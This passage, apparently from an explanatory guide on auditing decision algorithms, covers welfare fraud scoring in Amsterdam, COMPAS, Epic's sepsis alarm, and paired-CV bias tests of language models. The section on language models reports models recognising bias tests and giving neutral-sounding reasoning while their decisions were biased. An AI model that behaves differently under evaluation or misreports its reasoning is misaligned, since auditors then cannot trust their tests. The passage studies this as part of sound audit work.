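| Applications it flags | 200 | 400 |
| People it wrongly flags | 80 | 160 |
| People with nothing wrong | 800 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 26.7% |

The model flags twice as many people in the second group, so it also fails demographic parity and Amsterdam's own test (8% against 16%).

An engineer could lower the second group's false positive rate to 10%, but sensitivity or precision would have to change. If precision stays at 60%, sensitivity has to fall to 22.5%, and the model misses 310 of the 400 errors. If sensitivity stays at 60%, precision has to rise to 80%, and a flag then means something different in each group. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, if the model makes no mistakes, or if it catches nobody, though a model that catches nobody is useless.

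The formula rules out perfect equality on every measure when base rates differ and the model makes errors, but a poor model can still improve on several measures at once. Lighthouse Reports goes further than the formula supports when it compares the tradeoff to a game of whack-a-mole in which reducing one kind of bias always increases another.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The formula became well known because of COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among those who had not reoffended, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, but only 23% of white defendants. Among those who had, it had rated 48% of white defendants as low risk, but only 28% of Black defendants.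 Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) describes white people as twice as likely to get a mistaken "low risk" rating, but the ratio was about 1.7.

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the score meant much the same for both races. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to reoffend. Both sets of figures were correct, but ProPublica compared false positive rates and Northpointe compared precision. Because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended overall, a score with roughly equal precision could have had equal false positive rates only by flagging a much smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended.

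The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the formula above in a 2017 paper on the dispute. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result in 2016 for scores without a yes-or-no threshold. They showed that if a score is calibrated in each group, its average must differ between the groups for reoffenders, non-reoffenders or both, unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

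None of this settles whether COMPAS was fair. The proofs take the base rates as given, and the Broward County figures are based on new arrests, not new crimes. If the police were more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates came from policing.

### Ways around the conflict

One reply is that a system need not satisfy every definition of fairness, because the purpose of a decision shows which one matters most. When a flag brings a home visit and a delayed payment, there is a strong case for prioritising false positives. When it brings help, such as a place in the extra-care programme described earlier, someone who is missed loses more than someone wrongly flagged, so sensitivity should come first. Smart Check was a hard case because the city saw its flags as both harmful and helpful. An investigation burdens someone who has done nothing wrong,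 but catching an honest mistake early could save an applicant from debt.

People can also want different things from the same risk score. A judge needs it to mean the same for every defendant, while a defendant who will not reoffend cares about being mistaken for someone who will. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that equalising false positive rates generally requires different thresholds for different races, so courts would treat two people with the same estimated risk differently. They took this as a reason to prefer a single threshold. Their argument depends on the accuracy of the risk estimates, which may themselves be biased. The law offers no ready ranking of the fairness measures either. According to the Dutch research report *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie TUe* (2026), lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far the numerical tests overlap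 with the legal test for discrimination.

Another reply is that a more accurate model would shrink the conflict, though not remove it. If the invented model had precision and sensitivity of 90% instead of 60%, the two false positive rates would be 2.5% and 6.7%, a gap of about 4 percentage points instead of 17. Better data would help, but 15 facts about a person's housing and money could probably never support such accuracy.

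A city can also change what it does when the model flags an applicant. A phone call about a missing document harms a wrongly flagged applicant much less than a home visit does, so the choice of fairness definition matters less when a flag leads only to a call. Simpler forms might reduce mistakes and bring the base rates closer together. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam on its algorithms, suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

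### Reweighting the past

The original model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, according to the *MIT Technology Review* story *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025). Nationality was not an input to the model, but some of the inputs were evidently correlated with it.

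The city's data scientists responded by reweighting the training data, making some past cases count more than others when the model learns. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them investigation-worthy. Each investigation-worthy case could count as 1.25 cases if the applicant is Western and 0.83 if not. Each of the remaining cases would count as 0.83 for Western applicants and 1.25 for non-Western ones. Both groups would then have a base rate of 50% in the weighted data, so the model would gain less by using inputs that stand in for nationality. These numbers are invented, but Amsterdam shifted its weights in the same directions.

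Reweighting worked by the city's chosen measure, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in precision grew substantially. Flags on non-Dutch applicants had already been right more often, and reweighting probably made the model flag only the clearer cases among them.

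Among applicants with nothing wrong in their applications, full-time parents had been more likely than others to be flagged. Reweighting widened that gap, but the city did not notice because it had not looked for it. De Zwart had warned the city of a similar problem, writing that a model that treats migrants fairly on average might still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

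### What the pilot revealed

The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications in the spring and summer of 2023. This time, a flag could lead to a real investigation. According to Lighthouse Reports, the number of investigations rose, although the model was meant to reduce it, and the investigations it prompted were barely more likely to find a problem than those ordered by caseworkers.

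The bias had also changed direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The city had found roughly the same bias in its own caseworkers when it tested them for comparison, a check that few governments make.

The model probably flagged too many applications because of its training data. More than half of the roughly 3,400 past investigations it was trained on were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the city's benefit population. A model trained on such data will tend to overestimate how many applications need investigation, and a threshold that looks sensible on past investigations will be too low for ordinary applications. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could easily have fixed this.

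The reversal is harder to explain. The data scientists had tuned the weights to remove a gap among past applicants, and those weights may have overcorrected for the people who applied in 2023. Chance may also have played a part. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a rate 22% higher for women. The z-test used for the hiring software then gives z = 1.4, too small to rule out chance. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men and 24.4% of the women, z would be 2.1, just large enough to rule it out. A pilot of this size could show that the correction had not clearly worked, but it was too small to measure the new bias well.

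The city's own account is more favourable. Its project summary on openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform, describes the model as apparently better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis as inconclusive. Calling the bias analysis inconclusive seems fair, but the claim of fewer false positives is hard to reconcile with what Lighthouse Reports found. The disagreement may partly come from the lack of a direct comparison. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which left no simultaneous results to compare it with, although *MIT Technology Review* reports that a human reviewed the same applications. Lighthouse Reports published its counts and code, so its version is easier to check.

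### When the ground truth is itself biased

Both the model and the tests of its fairness depended on records of past investigations. Such records are a poor ground truth because a city learns the truth only about people it chose to investigate. Imagine two groups that make errors equally often, and caseworkers who are more suspicious of group A:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
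| Applications with an error | 100 | 100 |
| Investigations | 200 | 50 |
| Errors found | 60 | 30 |
| Errors found per investigation | 30% | 60% |
| Errors found per applicant | 6% | 3% |

The caseworkers investigate people in group A on slight suspicion and people in group B only when something looks badly wrong. If a model learns from all applications and treats the uninvestigated ones as correct, it will wrongly rate group A as twice as risky as group B. If it learns only from investigated applications, it will wrongly rate group B as twice as risky.

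Amsterdam trained its model only on investigated cases. Its caseworkers had wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, so they may have been investigating Dutch people on weaker grounds. That could have made non-Dutch applicants look riskier in the records than they were, which would fit the original model's behaviour. But a real difference in error rates between the two groups would produce the same pattern in the records.

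The labels may also be wrong for people the city investigated. The city admitted that deciding what counted as "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective. If investigators were harsher on non-Dutch applicants, some innocent people would appear in the data as true positives. The model would learn to flag others like them, and an auditor using the same labels would count those flags as correct. This problem is separate from choosing the wrong thing to predict, which can happen even when the records are accurate.

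*Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that an internal analysis at the UWV, the Dutch employee insurance agency, found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more heavily. In one region, they accounted for 44% of the files but 74% of the fines, according to Joop's *Grove discriminatie bij UWV, cliënten vaker en zwaarder gestraft*. These percentages don't show how much of the gap is due to discrimination, because they don't account for how often each group broke the rules. But a model trained to predict fines from these records would learn the whole gap, whatever its cause.

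The best remedy is to investigate some applications at random. The results represent everyone who applied, including people no caseworker would have suspected, which gives both the model and its auditors a more reliable ground truth. Meuwese and colleagues describe an expert committee's recommendation to use random samples alongside profiling for a similar model in Rotterdam. The drawback is that the city must knowingly investigate many people who have done nothing wrong. Random selection also doesn't correct for investigators who judge the same documents differently depending on the applicant.

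### Why the city stopped

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, would have liked about 12 more months to test and improve it. The city council backed the decision in April 2024. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

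More testing would not have satisfied some critics. De Zwart objects to judging citizens by patterns in other people's past behaviour, even if the errors are evenly distributed. Amnesty International wants a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government, and wants public bodies to stop using them even before a ban (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*).

The strongest argument against abandoning Smart Check is that caseworkers profile people too. When Amsterdam dropped the model, it went back to a screening process that the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, points out that going back was also a decision. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

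## Accuracy: a hospital alarm checked against patient records

Amsterdam could only guess how many errors its model had missed, because investigators never looked at most of the applications it passed. But a hospital records what happens to every patient until discharge, including those the model didn't flag, so an auditor can count missed cases as well as false alarms.

Auditors have repeatedly used such records to check an alarm for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, according to Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health system. Doctors can treat sepsis with antibiotics and fluids, but they have to recognise it early, when it looks like many other illnesses.

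Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals and health systems were using by 2021, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour and alerts staff if the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it with little information about it beyond Epic's own information sheet.

### The 2021 audit

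Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the scores with what happened to patients during 38,455 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. They were independent of Epic, but not of the hospital, which was a customer. They counted a patient as having sepsis if the records met the national surveillance criteria, or if they combined a sepsis diagnosis code with signs of inflammation and organ failure within six hours of each other. The alert threshold was a score of 6. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* gives most of the counts, and the rest of the four-outcome table follows from them:

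| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model caught 33% of the patients with sepsis and sent alerts about 18% of all patients. Its precision was 12%, so even if staff responded only to each patient's first alert, they would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021), if staff had reassessed patients at every score above the threshold, they would have needed 109 assessments to find each case of sepsis that began within the next four hours.

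The AUC, or area under the curve, attracted the most attention. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

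The table shows that the model classified 80% of patients correctly, while an alarm that never went off would have classified 93% correctly. The model's AUC of 0.63 is not the percentage of patients it classified correctly.

Singh told Malcom that the two sides had defined sepsis differently; he did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic had used billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it.

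Epic replied in a statement to TechTarget that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. These patients triggered an alert and had not received timely antibiotics. Identifying them matters because sepsis is so dangerous, but staff would have had to deal with about 38 alerts for each one. About 680 other patients with sepsis got neither an alert nor timely antibiotics.

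Epic also objected that the threshold was too low. It told Healthcare IT News that a higher one would suit attending physicians and nurses because it produces fewer false alarms. But the threshold used, a score of 6, was within the range Epic recommended, and raising it could only have increased the share of cases the model missed, which was already 67%.

### When the inputs contain the answer

The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input. This is a form of leakage, in which the inputs contain information about the answer that nobody would have when a prediction would be useful. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards looks accurate in the records but gives the doctor no new information.

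In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured the effect in 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores. They treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as signs that a doctor suspected sepsis.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
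|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores from before the first sign that a doctor suspected it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance on scores that could have given a doctor new information, though an auditor who included every score would have called it good. Timing made such a difference because doctors had usually acted first. In 85% of the sepsis cases, they gave one of the four orders before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

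Leakage is probably only part of the explanation, because the model also has less data early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUC also fell, by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's fell by 0.15, so reliance on doctors' behaviour seems to have made a real difference but not to account for the whole drop.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can train on their own patients. To define sepsis, Epic replaced billing codes with Sepsis-3, a common research definition that looks for a suspected infection together with failing organs. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Their verdict was more favourable, and it is easier to believe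 because Wong and co-author Singh had both worked on the critical 2021 audit.

To compare the sites fairly, Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
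| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The first version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a precision between 7% and 14%. The new version did better at every site. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, its AUC fell to between 0.80 and 0.90, a much smaller drop than Kamran and colleagues had found.

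Precision stayed low mainly because sepsis is rare. MetroHealth had the highest AUC and specificity of the four, yet its alerts were less likely to be right than Oregon's. Among 10,000 visits to MetroHealth, about 180 involve sepsis, and the model catches 108 of them. It also wrongly flags 4% of the other 9,820, which produces 393 false alarms. In Oregon, the model wrongly flags 12% of patients without sepsis, three times MetroHealth's rate, but it catches 384 of 640 sepsis cases per 10,000 visits. If sepsis were as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would be right.

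The 60% sensitivity figure leaves out some patients for whom the model had no reliable score. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if basic blood test results are not yet in, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no results yet. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. If they are counted as missed, sensitivity there falls to about 42%.

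An alarm already in use can also affect the records it is tested against. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if a doctor orders a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, and a false alarm can then count as a correct one. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that recorded sepsis was no more common than before the new version, which is reassuring but indirect evidence.

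Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by hiding the scores from staff. They ran the second version on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston and found an AUC of 0.89, similar to the other sites. For the same scores, the AUC ranged from 0.85 under the definition of sepsis that US health authorities use for surveillance to 0.94 under the one behind hospital quality ratings. Singh's explanation for the 2021 dispute therefore still matters, because two honest auditors can get quite different results from the same scores if they define sepsis differently.

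Dutta and colleagues write that accuracy did not drop significantly when they counted only scores from before doctors recognised sepsis. That holds for scores from before doctors ordered cultures or antibiotics, but with scores from before the first lactate test, the AUC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Precision also rose, so the restriction probably changed the mix of patients too, which makes it hard to say how much of the fall is due to leakage.

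In August 2025, Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of its sepsis model and that more than 100 organisations were still using the first. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a later review of published tests, which found that the model's average AUC was 0.65. Epic responded that most of those tests were of its older models. That is a fair defence of the new version, but the result is still a concern for hospitals using the old one.

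### Missed cases against false alarms

A hospital can't get rid of both kinds of error by moving the threshold. Dutta and colleagues report results for two settings, which translate into roughly these numbers of patients:

| | Catches 82% of cases | Catches 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases caught | 4,800 | 3,500 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 1,000 | 2,300 |
| False alarms | 37,300 | 14,000 |
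| Precision | 11% | 20% |

The stricter setting avoids about 23,000 false alarms but misses about 1,300 more patients with sepsis, or one for every 18 false alarms avoided. Whether that is a good trade depends on what staff do in response to an alert. Eighteen quick checks by a nurse seem justified to find one case of sepsis, but it would be much harder to defend 18 unnecessary courses of antibiotics, or so many alerts that staff learn to ignore them. Precision, the share of alerts that were correct, never rose above 50%, even at very high thresholds.

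The comparison of the four health systems also shows why a hospital can't use another hospital's threshold. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory.

### What a single AUC can hide

In about two-thirds of the visits that Dutta and colleagues studied, the patient went home from the emergency department. A patient with a sprained ankle is easy to rank below one with sepsis, and easy comparisons like this raise the AUC. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC was only 0.75. Accuracy was also lower in units with sicker patients. For sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly everyone has alarming test results.

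Age makes a large difference too. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version at three other Boston-area hospitals without training it on local patients. At the threshold Epic recommended for a first evaluation, the model caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but wrongly flagged about a third of those without sepsis. In patients under 34, it very rarely raised false alarms but caught only 35% of sepsis cases, a figure based on just 54 cases. Differences by race were smaller, and the frequency of sepsis in each group seemed to explain any that Wong and colleagues found.

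Tuttle and colleagues also show that measured accuracy depends heavily on what the auditor counts. Most audits give each patient one result, based on their highest score. The AUC was 0.86 by that method, with six false alerts for every true one. When the researchers instead checked, for each hour of a stay, whether a recent high score preceded sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly method is closer to what a nurse experiences. However, Dutta and colleagues got an AUC of 0.84 when they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, so the 0.62 may be partly due to the lack of local training and the way Tuttle and colleagues averaged the hours.

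Hospitals often mute an alarm for some hours after it goes off. In the hourly analysis, muting it for eight hours lowered the AUC to 0.53, close to chance, probably because early false alarms led to the muting of later alerts that would have been correct.

The AUC also does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If Epic halved every score, the AUC would stay the same. Dutta and colleagues sorted patients into ten groups by score, treated the scores as probabilities, and compared them with how often sepsis occurred. The average gap was 5 percentage points, which is large relative to the 2.9% of visits that involved sepsis. A doctor should therefore not read a score of 60 as a 60% risk.

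Accuracy can also change after an audit (auditors call this drift) as new kinds of patients arrive, laboratories change their routines, and doctors respond to the alarm itself. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC for every week of their study and found no drift, but the study lasted less than six months. Checking only the AUC may not be enough. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the first version ranked patients with and without Covid-19 about equally well but produced very different numbers of alerts.

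### Whether a weak alarm still helps

Defenders of the alarm can argue that patient survival is what matters, and none of these figures measures it. An alert that is wrong four times out of five might still save lives if it makes someone look at the right patient an hour sooner. Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

A sepsis alert has to come early to be useful. In two Texas emergency departments, the first version of the Epic sepsis model gave a median warning of zero minutes when it sent an alert, according to Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. Among the cases the second version caught, the median alert came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, depending on the site. The earlier warning helps the patient only if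 somebody acts on it.

The best-known evidence that Epic's model saves lives comes from Prisma Health in South Carolina, which compared deaths before and after it switched on alerts from the model's first version. The odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44%. Dutta and colleagues distrust the result because the study used billing codes to identify patients with sepsis, and an alarm can lead staff to diagnose milder cases. Suppose a hospital used to diagnose 100 patients a year with severe sepsis, of whom 20 died. With the alarm, it also diagnoses 50 patients with mild sepsis, of whom one dies. Mortality among diagnosed patients falls from 20% to 14%, although the alarm has saved nobody.

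A large randomised trial of a different alarm deals with this better. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* summarises the results for 60,055 patients on 45 wards in five hospitals. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alarm was hidden on every ward at first, then became visible on five more wards every two months, in random order. The researchers counted deaths among all patients on the wards, so extra diagnoses could not make the alarm look more effective than it was. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alarm. Staff who saw alerts were also more likely to order lactate tests and about twice as likely to order fluids.

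Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticizes the relative figure for making the benefit sound bigger than it was, and the trial for leaving out deaths after discharge. Both criticisms are fair. If 40 in 1,000 patients would otherwise die in hospital, a 15% reduction saves six of them, which would still be a very good result for a simple alert.

The trial supports the general defence, since its alarm, a short checklist of vital signs with no machine learning, was cruder than Epic's. But a nurse and a doctor both had to acknowledge each alert, and that may have mattered more than the accuracy of the rule. The trial is therefore weak evidence about hospitals where staff can dismiss Epic's alert. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which the first version of Epic's alarm did not lead to faster antibiotics. Neither Wong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues measured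 whether the second version reduces deaths.

### Predicting the wrong thing well

All these checks rest on the assumption that the model is predicting the right thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial score for which that assumption was wrong. US health systems used the score to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. The developer had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost, on the plausible theory that sicker people cost more.

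The researchers had the scores, bills and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses on average, but their care cost only 12% more. The health system was spending less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A model that predicted costs correctly would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

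The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An auditor who tested the score only against future costs could have passed it. So could one who compared selection rates, as the four-fifths rule does, because Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 18% of the programme, and so looked favoured. The researchers found the bias only because they could compare the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results, which the developer had not trained the model to predict.

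## Bias in language models that assess people

Obermeyer and colleagues needed thousands of medical records to find out which patients were sicker. An employer that uses a language model to screen CVs rarely has a comparable record of which applicants would have done the job well. An auditor can avoid this problem by inventing pairs of CVs that differ only in the name. Neither candidate in a pair deserves a better answer, so the auditor can recognise a consistent difference as bias without any ground truth.

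This is the paired test that activists once used on landlords, applied to a language model. Courts have also begun to deal with bias in hiring software. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

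### Building a paired test

The auditor starts with an application template that has blanks for the details that will vary. Gao and colleagues took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. Both candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The names came from lists that Bertrand and Mullainathan, and later Kline's team, had used to test human recruiters. The researchers then showed 14 models one candidate at a time and asked for a yes or no answer on whether to invite that person to a phone interview.

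Auditors usually indicate a person's demographic group with a name, but they also use pronouns, dialect, club memberships or a plain statement of the person's race. They need several names for each group because any single name may have associations of its own.

If a prompt lists several candidates, the auditor has to shuffle them. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found that being listed first improved a candidate's position by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to the largest demographic difference it measured. Sending the requests in random order also helps, so that a change in the service halfway through the audit affects all groups equally.

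Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same application can get different answers. An auditor can send each application several times to measure how large a gap chance alone produces, then compare that with the gap between groups. This comparison is easy to get wrong. In an early draft of *AgentFairBench* (2026), Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues divided the spread of scores across six groups by the difference between two runs of the same request. The ratio was about 2.4, which they took for substantial bias. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are, on average, 2.25 times as far apart as two random numbers, so a perfectly fair model would have had a ratio nearly as high.

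The last step is to analyse the answers by pair. Only pairs in which the two candidates get different answers reveal a gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs. It accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 of them (b) and only the Black-named candidate in 443 (c). The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12% of the total, so white names had an advantage of 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether luck could explain it:

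χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = 509² ÷ 1,396 = 186

If names made no difference, this number would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of these results were not significant after correction for multiple tests. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, while ten of the 12 newer models that Gao and colleagues tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

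Many individual decisions can change even when the average gap is small. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had a gap of 3 points but gave different answers in 15% of pairs. It accepted only the Black-named candidate in roughly 2,180 pairs and only the white-named one in 1,460. Some of these differences may be noise, because Gao and colleagues sent each application only once. They used a setting meant to remove randomness, but Vohra and Ravikiran point out that it does not guarantee identical answers.

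### What a pair leaves out

A paired test measures the combined effect of everything the changed words convey. Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, warn that a name can suggest citizenship as well as race and class. Morla and colleagues checked the names in their test and found that impressions of social class varied with race. If a model scores an applicant lower because of such a name, the auditor can't tell whether it responded to race or class. Either response harms the applicant, but the two may need different remedies.

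The test also misses bias that comes from the rest of the CV. A model that penalises career breaks may harm more women than men, yet it will treat two CVs with the same break identically. Names can also affect ratings without creating a gap between groups. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) adds a control CV without a name. A Gemini model rated an underqualified candidate lower with a name than without one, whether the name was male or female, so a test that compared only men with women could have missed this effect.

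Unrealistic inputs are a more serious problem. Gao and colleagues' models were given the employer, job title, location and date of each advertisement, but no description of the work. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) shows how much such details can matter. The models showed little bias when given a simple prompt that warned against discrimination. The researchers then added a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning sounded neutral, so an auditor who read only the explanations would have missed the bias.

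Removing names from CVs does not eliminate this bias. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous CVs, and some models treated graduates of historically Black colleges differently from graduates of mostly white ones. With white-box access to open models, the researchers found the internal values associated with race and gender and neutralised them, which kept every gap below 2.5 points.

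A model may also detect that it is being tested for bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names, the models ranked all four equally every time. Asked what the request was for, they usually called it a fairness or bias test. But the models also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties may just result from the otherwise identical text. To disguise the test, the researchers gave the candidates different qualifications and rotated the names so that those associated with each race appeared on strong and weak applications equally often. The models then rarely described the request as a fairness test, and the researchers detected no racial gap in the rankings.

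### Why studies disagree about who benefits

Published results conflict. University of Washington researchers found that models ranking CVs favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11%. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found a slight preference for women and non-white candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran made 36 planned comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

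The studies disagree partly because they tested different kinds of model. The University of Washington study used embedding models, which turn texts into numbers and rank them by similarity, whereas most of the others used chatbots. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that chatbots favour women and minorities because of post-training, the later stage of training in which developers try, among other things, to correct bias. Gao and colleagues' results fit this explanation, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not compare any model before and after post-training. The explanation is plausible but still needs a direct test.

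The bias found also depends on what a model is asked. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in twelve versions. Every model gave the male versions higher average estimates, by 1% to 2.8%. One of the five was a DeepSeek model, and Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 was more likely to invite women to interview. The two studies may have used different DeepSeek versions, but their findings are compatible, since a model can invite more women and still suggest paying them less.

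The gap Keita and colleagues found also depended on how gender was signalled. Their male and female versions differed in descriptive wording as well as in names and pronouns, so a man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic". In a further experiment with 300 CVs, they tested the two kinds of signal separately. Male-coded wording raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role they tested, but a male name, title and pronouns did so clearly in only four. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels, and found that conclusions about bias changed with the signal used.

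Opposite biases within a group can also cancel out in the group's average. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 invented CVs in which leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. An auditor who looked only at race could miss both effects.

Studies also differ in how small a gap they can detect. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to their data to see which ones their method would detect. It reliably found large gaps but not the smallest, so their result is evidence against large effects of names in those tests but doesn't rule out gaps of the size Gao and colleagues found. Overall, the evidence doesn't support a general claim that language models favour one group. An employer needs to test its own model with its own prompt and realistic CVs.

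### The same test a year later

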